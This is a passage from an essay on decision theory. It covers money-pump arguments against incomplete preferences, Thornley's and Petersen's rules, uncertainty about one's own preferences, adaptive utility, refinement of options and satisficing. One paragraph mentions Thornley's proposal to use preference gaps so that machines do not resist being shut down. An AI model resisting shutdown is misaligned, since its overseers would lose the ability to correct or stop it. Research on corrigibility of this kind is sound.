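Thornley proves that the rule never makes Clara act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule forbids X because she likes it less than A, but she likes Y even less than X. By transitivity, she also likes Y less than A. Both remaining options are therefore worse than A, so she wouldn't have turned A down if she had looked ahead. If she couldn't look ahead, her loss results from ignorance and doesn't show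 that anything is wrong with her preferences.

The academic cannot avoid exploitation by refusing every offer, because he would have to turn down an assistant professorship that he prefers to what he has. Circular preferences lead to losses because the agent wants to take each step, whereas an agent with a gap in its preferences is only permitted to take the steps and can decline one without giving up anything it wants.

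Mandler recommends a simpler policy for people who can't form a preference, sticking with the status quo. He argues that this protects their interests and that some of the "status quo bias" found by behavioural economists may therefore be sensible. The policy needs no foresight, and Clara could keep the dealer from exploiting her by keeping the egg. But she could also miss a gain. If the dealer were willing to give her the egg plus a dollar for the album, she would never find out, because she would have refused to take the album.

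### Gustafsson's longer pump

Gustafsson doesn't rely on the two-trade pump either. It is a poor way to exploit anyone, because Clara might stop after the first trade and leave the dealer with an egg instead of an album. He also argues that a cautious agent would refuse the first trade, because she might end up with something worse than the egg and can't end up with anything she prefers to it. He then designs a longer pump that exploits this caution.

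The dealer makes up to four offers for the egg, and the trading ends as soon as Clara accepts one:

1. the egg less $1
2. the egg less $2
3. the album
4. the album less $1

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg. At the fourth, she would have no preference, so she might accept or refuse. At the third, she should therefore take the album, because refusing might leave her with the album less $1 and could not get her anything she prefers to the album. At the second, she is then choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might accept or refuse. At the first, refusing might leave her with the egg less $2, and it seems to lead to nothing she prefers to the egg less $1. So she accepts and pays $1 to keep an egg she already owned.

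Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. If Clara has turned down the album, she won't take the album less $1. If she has turned down the egg less $1, she won't take the egg less $2. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves her with either the egg or the album, so she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson objects to letting past options count. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. By the fourth offer, Clara can no longer get the album at full value, so he regards her having turned it down as a sunk cost. He concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. But he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan for an option that one likes no less.

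The strength of this reply depends on what the pump is supposed to show. Gustafsson wants to show that gaps are irrational. If rationality doesn't forbid Clara from making the second trade with the dealer, then being rational doesn't protect her. The AI argument, however, is about what a machine will do. A machine is safe from the pump if it follows Thornley's rule, whether or not rationality requires it to, and its designers could build the rule in. So even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, it doesn't follow that advanced machines will have complete preferences.

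Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and treat the dispute as a reason to doubt Gustafsson's assumption about past options. They note that many decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill in the gaps to get a complete, consistent ranking. Clara's preferences meet this condition because one can place the album above or below all versions of the egg. The academic's preferences fail it because they are circular, and adding more preferences can't remove a circle.

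### Committing in advance

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with gaps in their preference rankings do worse than they could, and that they can gain by committing to trades that fill those gaps. The agent they considered accepts a trade only if it prefers the new item to the one it has.

Such an agent could gain by committing to trades in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Clara starts with the egg or the album. If she starts with the egg, the dealer will offer her the album for it. If she starts with the album, he will offer her the egg plus $1. In either case, Clara doesn't prefer what she is offered to what she has, so she refuses and has an even chance of ending up with the egg or the album. But if she commits before the toss to accept whichever offer she gets, she still has an even chance of ending up with the album, and otherwise gets the egg plus $1 instead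 of the egg alone. If one offer were more common than the other, she could keep her chance of the album the same by committing to accept the more common offer only some of the time.

Once she has committed, Clara acts as if she ranked the egg plus $1 above the album and the album above the egg. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps in a ranking are unstable, because an agent that can commit or modify itself has a reason to fill them.

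Whether the commitment is a gain depends on how to compare gambles when preferences have gaps. If the coin falls one way, Clara gets the album instead of the egg; if it falls the other way, she gets the egg plus $1 instead of the album. In neither case does she prefer what she gets to what she would otherwise have had, so one principle permits her not to prefer the commitment. Another principle, called stochastic dominance, requires her to prefer it because the chances are the same and one of the outcomes is better. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends this second principle, which Wentworth and Lorell's argument depends on. The principle seems right here, since the commitment changes Clara's prospects only by adding a dollar to the egg.

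The independence axiom is less secure. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that, over a rich enough range of outcomes, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both independence and another plausible principle about gambles. It suggests giving up independence.

The argument also depends on Clara looking ahead when she commits but not when she trades. If she compares whole plans before the toss, she can reject "refuse both offers" because "accept both offers" gives her better prospects. Other plans remain open, such as accepting only the album. She thus gets the benefit of the commitment without having to decide how the egg and the album compare in general.

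### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen replied to Wentworth and Lorell in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a general rule for planning of this kind. He builds on a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, an agent eliminates every option it likes less than some other option, and then every option it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen applies this rule to plans and has the agent remember how they compared earlier. Among the plans acceptable now, the agent picks any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. When Clara holds the album, the plan of taking the egg less $1 fails this test because keeping the egg was better.

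The rule only breaks ties, so following it never requires the agent to choose against a preference. Petersen proves that an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result covers agents that predict their own later choices, even under uncertainty. Such agents can still lose out if they use Bradley's rule without the added memory.

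An agent that doesn't know an offer is coming still can't plan for it, and may keep the egg when taking the album would have led to the egg plus $1. Petersen points out that agents with complete preferences can also regret choices they made without knowing what would follow.

Petersen also asks whether an agent following the rule gradually turns into one with complete preferences, because Thornley has proposed using gaps in preferences to design machines that don't resist being shut down. The proposal fails if the gaps close. Petersen gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have gone to the water. When unforeseen options turn up, the rule can force an agent to take one of two options it can't rank. Petersen proves that this never closes all the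 gaps. If the options fall into several groups that the agent can't compare with one another, its choice between the best of each group stays arbitrary.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely has the agent complete all its preferences at the start, when it picks its plan. This fairly describes the agent's observable behavior, since after picking a plan it acts like an agent with a complete ranking, at least in the situations the plan covers. But the objection doesn't restore the prediction that agents with incomplete preferences will lose out unless they acquire a coherent objective. The agent avoids losses whichever plan it picks, and its choice doesn't reveal a preference it already had.

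### Having no ranking and not knowing it

Clara might have a ranking of the egg and the album that she doesn't know about, rather than having none, as assumed so far. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one were to compare them. Someone who has never compared two options can therefore still have a preference between them, just as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. Only someone who would fail to rank the options on comparison has a gap in their preferences. This leaves open how long the comparison may take, which was also the difficulty with Ines's extra week of thought.

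Thornley's rule protects her from the dealer in either case, but if she has a hidden preference, she can still lose without being money-pumped. For example, if she would much prefer the album after thinking about it properly, keeping the egg is a mistake by her own standard, even though she has made no bad trade.

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to tell gaps in a ranking from ties. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's version. A diner tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Pie with whipped cream is tastier than plain pie. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet, but the diner finds that it isn't. So the plain pie is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the sorbet in taste.

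Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options. Chang uses "incommensurable" more narrowly, for options with no common unit of measurement, and such options can be easy to rank. Watching television and falling in love share no unit, but most people can say which they would rather do. She describes the pie and the sorbet as "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Options on a par are comparable, and a person can settle the choice by committing to one of them. Clara's preferences over A, B and A− look the same whether the egg and the album are on a par or can't be compared, so the distinction makes no difference to the dealer.

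The test rules out a tie, but someone who doesn't know her own ranking can give the same answers as someone whose ranking is incomplete. Suppose the album is worth somewhere between $1,000 less and $1,000 more to Clara than the egg, with every amount in that range equally likely in her view. There is a 50 per cent chance that the egg is better. Adding a dollar to it raises the chance to 50.05 per cent, so she will still say that she can't tell. Her choices might be more informative. If she assigned these exact probabilities and went by the average, the extra dollar would make her choose the egg, but people rarely have such exact probabilities about their own preferences. Preference data for training AI systems usually can't separate these cases either, because people must always pick one of the options, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*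 (2025) notes.

Chang answers that ignorance can't explain the dessert case, because the diner has tried both desserts and is the authority on how they taste to her. This is fairly convincing for desserts, but much less so for one of Goodman's other examples, a donor who can't decide between Save the Children and Greenpeace, since the donor may well be unsure what matters more. To rule out ignorance, one would have to know whether the choice would still be hard with full knowledge of everything relevant, and nobody can check that.

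### Keeping every weighting

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a procedure for choosing that doesn't require an answer to this question. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), Levi thought conflicts between values could go unresolved because the agent lacks the time to reconcile them or because no single trade-off is correct. London and Mohseni add a third reason, that some trade-offs may be possible but morally wrong. In all these cases, Levi's agent considers every way of weighting the relevant values and rules out any option that isn't best under at least one weighting.

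Suppose Ines cares about relief from pain and about the use of her hand, but can't say how much weight each should get. One treatment scores 10 for relief and 0 for use, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third treatment always totals 4, and at least one of the others totals 5 or more. Levi therefore rules out the third treatment, although neither of the others beats it under every weighting. If it scored 6 on both, Levi would allow it, because it would be best when the weights are nearly equal.

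If several options remain, the agent turns to second-order values. Ines might prefer whichever remaining treatment is easier to reverse. If her second-order values also conflict, she repeats the procedure with them. Levi calls this ordered system a value structure, and some of the choices it produces don't fit any single utility function. In a related result, Nau (2006) proves in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms yields a set of utility functions instead of one. London and Mohseni prefer to resolve some conflicts by refining the values.

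Ines's doctor could apply the same idea to her uncertain answers about living with the pain and keep every utility that fits those answers. An operation with an 80 per cent chance of success is worse than the drug under all of these utilities, so he can rule it out without knowing the exact number.

Levi's procedure doesn't protect an agent from the dealer if the agent applies it to one trade at a time. At the start, Clara can rule out choosing the egg less $1, because keeping the egg is better under every weighting. Once she has swapped the egg for the album, only the album and the egg less $1 are left, and each is best under some weighting, so the procedure permits either. To avoid losing the dollar, she has to choose a plan before the first trade and keep to it, or remember what she gave up.

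## Formal models of an agent uncertain about its own preferences

Levi's procedure treats every remaining weighting equally, however unlikely the agent thinks it is. An agent that can assign probabilities to the candidate rankings could instead average over them, as Amy did over the outcomes of approaching the lost dog. Economists, control engineers and philosophers have built several models of this kind. All of them drop the assumption that the agent knows how it ranks the options it will finally choose among, but they tend to make a similar assumption elsewhere.

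### Tastes that are still to come

The least controversial kind of preference uncertainty is about future preferences. A student choosing a career can't be sure what she will care about at fifty. The organisational theorist James March described choice as resting on guesses about both consequences and future preferences. *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, by the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1962), was an early treatment of the subject. Witsenhausen complained in *On the Uncertainty of Future Preferences* (1974) that long-range planners still largely ignored it.

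Witsenhausen was a control theorist at Bell Laboratories who studied how to steer a system over time. His example was American energy policy, which people judged by different standards in 1973 than in 1953, giving more weight to the environment. Planners in 1953 couldn't have foreseen how far opinion would change, but he thought they should have allowed for the possibility that it would.

He imagined a committee that meets in every period and judges the whole history of the system, past and future, by the utility function it holds at the time. He suspected that in practice such a committee treats its current opinion as final. It works out the best plan, carries out the first step, and then plans again at the next meeting using the opinion it holds by then. This "assumed permanence" procedure is convenient because nobody has to model how opinions change, but it can lead to commitments that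 are hard to reverse.

Suppose a dam is worth 10 by the committee's present standard and a set of smaller projects is worth 7. There is a 0.4 chance that opinion will turn, in which case the dam will be worth −20 and the smaller projects 5. Under assumed permanence, the committee builds the dam. Averaging over the two opinions gives a different answer:

dam: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

smaller projects: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2

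Witsenhausen called a rule of this kind the hindsight criterion. Under it, the committee chooses the policy that it expects to look best according to its final opinion. He admitted that this makes sense only if there is a right thing to do and the committee gets better at recognising it. He thought historians would accept such improvement as a slight trend at best. One compromise is to look ahead only a limited time, perhaps to the next election.

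### Preference for flexibility

Witsenhausen also noticed that decision makers may reject the plan that is best by their present preferences in favour of one that leaves more room for adjustment. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed what an observer can infer from such behaviour. His agent first chooses a menu and later chooses one item from it. A preference in this theorem is a disposition to choose between menus, and it has to meet three conditions:

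1. The agent's ranking of menus is complete and transitive.
2. A menu is at least as good as any menu that offers only some of its items.
3. If adding certain items to a menu makes it no better, then adding them also makes no difference once the menu contains other items as well.

The third condition is the least obvious. Suppose a diner gains nothing when tofu is added to a menu of chicken and fish. This suggests that she can't imagine an evening when she would prefer tofu to both chicken and fish. She should then also gain nothing when tofu is added to a menu of chicken, fish and beef.

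Kreps proved that if there are finitely many items, a ranking of menus meets these conditions exactly when some list of possible tastes, with a utility function u for each taste s, represents it in the form

V(menu) = sum over tastes s of the highest u(x, s) among the items x on the menu

Take two equally likely tastes. One values curry at 10 and soup at 0, and the other values soup at 10 and curry at 0. A menu with only curry is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and so is a menu with only soup. A menu with both is worth 10, because the diner will get a dish she values at 10 whichever taste she turns out to have. (In the formula, the probabilities are already multiplied into u, so each taste contributes 5.)

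A diner who knew her taste in advance would value a menu at the value of its best item, so she would never prefer two menus combined to the better of the two. Kreps's diner can strictly prefer the combined menu to either one alone, because she doesn't know whether she will want curry or soup. Her choices between menus are consistent despite this uncertainty.

But she does need to know how she ranks the menus. Six dishes make 63 possible menus, so the known-preference assumption now covers 63 items instead of six. The theorem shows only that she chooses as if her tastes were uncertain. Someone who knows exactly what she will order, but enjoys having a choice, could rank the menus in the same way.

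Different lists of tastes can also lead to the same ranking of menus in Kreps's model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let the agent choose among menus of gambles, which makes the set of possible later preferences essentially unique. Their agent may also sometimes prefer a smaller menu, which violates Kreps's second condition. People don't always want to satisfy the tastes they expect to have. A dieter, for example, might prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve cake.

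Even when the set of tastes is unique, earlier models of this type can't separate the agent's tastes from her beliefs about how likely they are, as Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*. For example, a 0.5 chance of valuing curry at 10 contributes 5 to the value of a menu, and so does a 0.25 chance of valuing it at 20. Sadowski lets the agent's choice of menu depend on outside information. Ahn and Sarver combine her choice of menu with her later choices from it. If she orders curry on a quarter of evenings, the contribution of 5 must come from a 0.25 chance of valuing it at 20.

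This inference is valid only if the diner correctly anticipated her later choices. Ahn and Sarver also describe agents who completely overlook some of their future tastes. Such an agent may happily commit to a menu of curry alone, and an observer could not detect the oversight from her choice of menu.

### Averaging over possible utility functions

Someone can also be unsure what she prefers now. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot modelled this in the 1970s under the name "adaptive utility". Their agent has a utility function with an unknown parameter. She initially assigns probabilities to the parameter's possible values, then updates them by Bayes' rule as she experiences the results of her choices.

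This gives her a reason to experiment. Suppose a woman has moved to a new town. Her usual café is worth 6 per lunch. A restaurant serving fermented fish is worth 10 if she turns out to like the food and 0 if she doesn't, and she thinks both are equally likely. For a single lunch she should go to the café, because the restaurant's expected utility is only 5. But with two lunches ahead of her, she could try the restaurant first and return only if she likes it:

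5 + (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 13

Two lunches at the café give 12. Over ten lunches, trying the restaurant first gives 5 + 9 × 8 = 77, compared with 60 for always choosing the café. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, therefore describe early exploration as an investment that yields information. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, presents adaptive utility theory as generalising classical Bayesian decision theory to agents whose preferences are initially uncertain. He adds that the theory had received little attention since Cyert and DeGroot introduced it.

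Uncertainty of this kind doesn't prevent the agent from having a coherent objective. If she has credence c₁ in utility function u₁, c₂ in u₂, and so on, she can combine them into

ū(x) = c₁u₁(x) + c₂u₂(x) + …

An agent who maximises the expected value of ū satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, even though she doesn't know which utility function is hers. An observer who saw only one lunch couldn't distinguish the newcomer from someone who knows that she values the restaurant at 5. The difference appears when the newcomer can learn about her preferences by trying the restaurant, because someone who already knew that it was worth 5 to her would never go there, even with ten lunches ahead.

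The newcomer arguably does know her preferences, since she wants good lunches and is merely ignorant about fish. This description fits less well when a person doesn't know how much honesty should count against kindness, because there may be no further goal that both serve. One can still say that this person prefers to act on her true values, whatever they are, but she can't use that preference to rank her options until she has some idea of what those values might be.

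### The choice of scale

Averaging also requires something that none of the candidate functions can supply. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in a utility function that favours option a over option b by 1, and credence 0.4 in one that favours b over a by 1. The expected advantage of a is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2

so a wins. Now double every number in the second function. It still represents exactly the same preferences, including those over gambles, but the advantage of a becomes

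0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

and b wins.

If the agent knew which function was hers, the doubling would make no difference, because every option's expected utility would double and the order would stay the same. In the average, doubling the second function doubles only part of the sum. This has the same effect as increasing the agent's credence in that function from 0.4 to about 0.57. (Adding a constant to the second function is still harmless, since it raises a and b equally.)

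Witsenhausen noticed this difficulty when he considered adding up a committee's evaluations from different periods. He called the choice of the sum arbitrary and noted that it depends on the scaling at each time. His hindsight criterion has the same defect if the final opinion is uncertain. In the dam example, measuring the changed opinion's utilities in units ten times as large turns −20 and 5 into −2 and 0.5. The dam then scores 5.2 and the smaller projects 4.4, so the committee builds the dam instead of the smaller projects.

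Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have the same trouble with competing moral theories, and they have proposed ways of putting the candidates on a common scale. A simple one is to set the best available option at 1 and the worst at 0 in every function. With only a and b available, a wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add an option c:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function (credence 0.6) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
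| Second function (credence 0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent has no reason to choose c, since a is better under the first function and equally good under the second. But adding c widens the range of the first function from 1 to 2. After normalisation, that function assigns 1 to a, 0.5 to b and 0 to c, while the second function is unchanged. The averages are now 0.6 for a and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 for b, so the agent switches from a to b.

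Another proposal is to give every function the same variance across the options, but adding c still reverses the ranking of a and b. Without c, each function scores its preferred option 2 higher than the other after normalisation, and a wins. With c, the first function scores a about 1.22 higher than b, and the second scores b about 2.12 higher than a. Weighted by credence, these differences are 0.73 and 0.85, so b ranks above a.

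The agent could avoid this dependence on the menu by normalising once over all possible outcomes. The first method would then work only if there is a best and a worst possible outcome. Normalising this way also removes information she may need. If she thinks she either cares passionately about something or hardly cares at all, equalising the functions treats the two possible preferences as equally strong.

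Ines could also anchor the scale to particular outcomes. Witsenhausen notes that ratios of differences can be compared across utility functions even though the raw numbers can't, which suggests choosing two reference outcomes and measuring everything else by the distance between them. But the result depends on which outcomes she chooses. Suppose a month without pain is worth $1,000 under one of her candidate functions and $2,000 under the other. If the anchor is $1,000, the month is worth twice as much under the second function as under the first. If the anchor is the month, it is worth the same under both, and every value in the second function is half what it was with the $1,000 anchor. In the example of a and b, a change of that size reversed the decision.

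The remaining method is to ask the agent. If she would be indifferent between a and b at a credence of two thirds in the first function, the difference between a and b on the second function counts twice as much as the difference on the first, and she can use that ratio in other decisions. This method is easier to defend than the others because the scale reflects her own trade-offs. But she must be able to find the point of indifference, and Ines couldn't do that even for a single operation.

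### Evidence about one's own utility

To update by Bayes' rule, an agent needs to know how probable an observation would be under each candidate function. Suppose the newcomer would enjoy her first taste of fermented fish with probability 0.8 if she is the kind of person who likes it, and with probability 0.2 if she isn't. Enjoying it then raises her credence that she is that kind of person from 0.5 to 0.8.

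This treats enjoyment as a sign of preference, which is reasonable when she is choosing lunch. But if she is unsure whether she objects to eating animals, she can't find out from how the fish tastes. She would have to rely on arguments, on whether she later regrets the meal, or on what people like her have concluded, and it is much harder to say how probable such evidence would be under each hypothesis.

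Her own choices may seem like better evidence, since economists often infer preferences from choices. Suppose the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 picks option a, and an observer with the same credences believes that people with the first utility function pick a 90% of the time, while people with the second pick it 10% of the time. The observer should then raise the probability of the first function from 0.6 to 0.93. A second such choice would raise it to 0.99.

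The agent herself can't reason this way. She picked a because she had credence 0.6 in the first function, and she would have picked it whichever function was hers, so the choice is no evidence for either. If she forgot this and updated like the observer, two choices would take her from a mild leaning to near certainty, even though she had learned nothing.

An agent who is uncertain about her own preferences can learn about them from a choice she makes if something other than her credences influenced it. Someone who tosses a coin to decide and is disappointed by the result has learned something about what she wants. A machine that is uncertain about a person's preferences is in a better position to learn from that person's choices, because they don't usually depend on the machine's credences.

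Choices also affect which evidence an agent gets later. The newcomer has a 0.2 chance of disliking her first taste even if she is the kind of person who likes the dish. If that happens and she goes back to the café, eating lunch there won't correct her mistake.

### Refining an option before choosing it

In adaptive utility, the agent has a list of options and a list of candidate utility functions. London and Mohseni consider an agent who hasn't yet drawn all the distinctions that matter to her. They use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and every proposition can be divided into more specific ones. A proposition's utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the ways it could be true.

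Suppose Tom is thinking of leaving his job to study music. He treats "study music" as a single act worth 6, and keeping the job is worth 5. Refining the act means dividing it into "study music and perform" and "study music and compose", and judging what each is worth. Before doing this, Tom assigns probability 1/4 to finding that performing is worth 9 and composing 3, 1/4 to the reverse, and 1/2 to finding that both are worth 6. If he enrols without refining the act, he thinks he is equally likely to perform or compose.

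London and Mohseni impose two conditions on such expectations. Under their reflection principle, the utility that an agent now assigns to an act must equal the utility that she expects to assign to it after refinement:

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two finer acts, and q is the probability that she does the first, given that she does A. Tom meets the condition because the average is 6 in all three cases. The other condition is that he thinks the finer acts might differ in value.

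Under these conditions, refining the act that currently looks best has strictly positive expected value. The proof is short. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is greater whenever they differ. After refinement, Tom can choose the better variant, so he expects

1/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 9 + 1/2 × 6 = 7.5

instead of 6. London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize", and that agents should treat their utility functions as provisional hypotheses.

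The theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. For a single agent, discovering that one values composing more seems little different from discovering a fact about composing. London and Mohseni distinguish the two mainly because refinement also helps in games, where extra information can do harm.

### Costs, control and what reflection finds

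Reflection takes time. If it costs Tom 1, he should still reflect, but if it costs 2, he should enrol without reflecting further. London and Mohseni show that when each refinement in a series has the same cost, the agent should continue as long as the next refinement's expected gain is at least that cost. If successive refinements have expected gains of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and each costs 0.5, Tom should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 1.1.

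The stopping rule relies on the assumption that each refinement is worth less than the one before. This may often be wrong, because a distinction can be useless until the agent has drawn another. Suppose the first refinement would gain Tom 0.1 and the second 3, at a cost of 1 each. Under the rule, he would make neither, although making both would leave him 1.1 better off. He also has to estimate these gains, which takes time.

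Tom gains only if he can choose between the finer acts. If he had divided "study music" into "study music and succeed" and "study music and fail", he would have drawn a finer distinction but gained no new option. London and Mohseni's definition excludes this case because it requires a refinement to produce acts. A person who starts to reflect may not know whether she will find new options or only new possible outcomes.

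The most basic assumption is that the agent already has a ranking for reflection to discover. In London and Mohseni's model, the agent's coarse utilities are part of a complete utility function, the one she would have if she had evaluated every possible refinement. Suppose instead that performing and composing are both worth exactly 6 to Tom, and that his ratings of 9 and 3 come from his mood on the day he reflects. He picks the variant he rated 9 and gets 6, but he gains 3 by the theorem's measure, which uses his later rating. The theorem therefore suits someone with a ranking she hasn't discovered. If Tom has no ranking to discover, reflection may still give him a preference, but it doesn't follow that acting on it serves him better than acting on another preference he could have formed.

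The reflection principle is also demanding. If Tom expects that he will find studying music less attractive after a closer look, he should now lower the utility he assigns to it. That is good advice, but a person who has thought little about an option has probably not made this adjustment.

### Awareness growth

Philosophers call it "awareness growth" when an agent comes to consider possibilities she had never thought of. Someone who can't list what might happen may still prefer to keep her options open, and Kreps later reinterpreted preference for flexibility as a model of such unforeseen contingencies. Dekel and colleagues' work therefore addresses a related problem.

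London and Mohseni relate their work to Richard Bradley's account of awareness growth, on which an agent who becomes aware of new possibilities keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones. London and Mohseni relax this rule, since thinking about an act in detail can make it seem more or less likely. Suppose Tom gives "study music" a probability of 0.5, "keep the job" 0.3 and "travel" 0.2. If the two variants of studying then seem to have a combined probability of 0.7, all the numbers must be rescaled to add up to 1. Studying gets about 0.58, the job 0.25 and travel 0.17. The job and travel keep their ratio to each other but not to studying.

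London and Mohseni also include a catch-all act, "something else", whose refinements are the acts that the agent has never considered. The reflection principle then requires her utility for "something else" to equal the utility she expects to give it once she has thought of the details. Tom can reasonably expect his plans to contain a few surprises, because they have before, but it is much less clear what could justify assigning a particular utility to options he has never imagined.

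### Conflicts between values and between people

Refinement can sometimes resolve a conflict between values without anyone deciding how to weigh them. Suppose telling a friend some bad news scores 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, while keeping quiet scores 2 and 6. On reflection, the agent distinguishes two ways of telling him. Doing it gently and in private scores 8 and 7, and doing it bluntly at dinner scores 8 and −3. The gentle version is at least as good as every alternative on both values. London and Mohseni prove that such an option turns up with positive probability, though the probability may be tiny. Their theorem also assumes that the agent's expectations allow for such an option, which is most of what it concludes.

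They then consider zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They start with two players who have two acts each. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both must randomise between their acts. One player then divides an act into two variants. By the reflection principle, the resulting changes in payoff average zero for both players. But sometimes both players prefer the same variant, and the worse one drops out of play. This removes the bad surprises in these cases and keeps the good ones, so the expected total payoff rises above zero.

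This result doesn't apply to chess or poker, where the rules keep the game zero-sum. It also concerns only the total payoff in whichever equilibrium has the highest total, so one player may still lose. The theorem requires only that the changes in the two players' payoffs are not perfectly opposed, but the proof assumes a stronger condition, that the changes are not negatively correlated.

In their last result, which is about bargaining, London and Mohseni claim that refinement raises both parties' expected payoffs and that the gains grow as their preferences diverge. They use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. If they can only divide it, each gets half, worth 0.5. Then they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker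 wants the rind, so each takes all of the part they want and gets 1. If each instead put a weight of 0.8 on the part they wanted and 0.2 on the other, and valued each part in proportion to how much of it they got, each would get 0.8.

The proof assumes that neither party does worse under this solution when more agreements become possible, and this is false in general. Suppose the arborist wants only seeds. The baker gives seeds and rind equal weight but can use only half the rind. Dividing everything equally gives the arborist 0.5 and the baker 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, with a product of 0.375. If they can divide the parts separately, the product is highest, at 0.5, when the arborist takes all the seeds and the baker all the rind. The arborist's value then rises from 0.5 to 1, but the baker's falls from 0.75 to 0.5. (The theorem requires the value of each part to rise at a steadily falling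 rate, but a slight change to the example would meet that condition with almost the same result.) Both parties might still gain on average over all the weights they could turn out to have, but the proof doesn't establish this.

### Experiences that change preferences

London and Mohseni set aside uncertainty about transformative experiences, which the philosopher L. A. Paul has made prominent. Paul argues that a person can't know beforehand what some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are like, and that these experiences may also change what she cares about.

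An agent could handle her ignorance of what parenthood is like by assigning probabilities to how good it might be, as the newcomer did with fermented fish. The change in her preferences is a different problem, because it remains even if she can predict it exactly. Suppose Nadia now values a life without children at 7 and a life with a child at 5. Having a child would change those values to 2 and 9, while not having one would leave them as they are. Either way, she would prefer the life she chose. She has no unknown utility function to learn about, and if she later preferred having a child, that wouldn't be evidence that she had wanted one all along.

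Under assumed permanence, Nadia remains childless. Under Witsenhausen's hindsight criterion, having a child scores 9 by the preferences she would then have, and not having one scores 7, so she chooses to have a child. But halving the scale of the parent's utility function turns the 9 into 4.5 and reverses the decision. Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people in her position should take a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. That also requires a common scale, and Nadia must decide how much weight to give each self.

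London and Mohseni say that their theorems apply only when an agent specifies more precisely the commitments it already has. This can be hard to distinguish from a change in those commitments. If Tom spends a year trying out composition and ends up loving it, he may have discovered that composing was worth 9 to him from the start, or the year may have changed him so that it is now worth 9. The theorems apply only in the first case, and Tom might be unable to tell which case he is in.

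## Agents with limited means that discover their ends by acting

Some economists, organisation theorists and philosophers think that agents with limited time, knowledge and concepts often have no settled preference ranking. On their view, Tom may have formed his preference during his year of composing, in which case thinking beforehand could not have revealed it.

### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", described his task in 1955 as replacing "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*).

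His best-known suggestion was that people satisfice, meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop. Suppose Lena wants a flat that costs at most $900 a month and is within half an hour of her work. She takes the first one that meets both conditions. If nearly every flat meets them, she gets choosier, and if none of the first dozen does, she relaxes a limit. She never has to decide how many minutes of travel are worth $100 in rent. If two flats would both be good enough, she takes whichever she sees first, so her choice doesn't show that she prefers it to the other.

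An economist can reply that Lena is maximising after all, once we count the time she spends searching. Suppose flats are worth between 0 and 100 to her, all values are equally likely, and each viewing takes time worth 2 on the same scale. If her best flat so far is worth t, the expected gain from one more viewing is (100 − t)²/200. This equals 2 when t is 80, so she should take the first flat worth at least 80. The best policy is therefore a kind of satisficing. But to work out the 80, Lena has to know what every flat would be worth to her on a numerical scale, how those values are distributed, and what her time is worth on that scale. That is more self-knowledge than the known-preference assumption requires, and Simon's agent was meant to need less.

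### March's second guess

A choice rests on two guesses, one about its consequences and one about the chooser's future preferences. By 1978, behavioural researchers had spent twenty years turning doubts about the first guess into theories of bounded rationality. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, published that year, March wanted to do something similar for the second.

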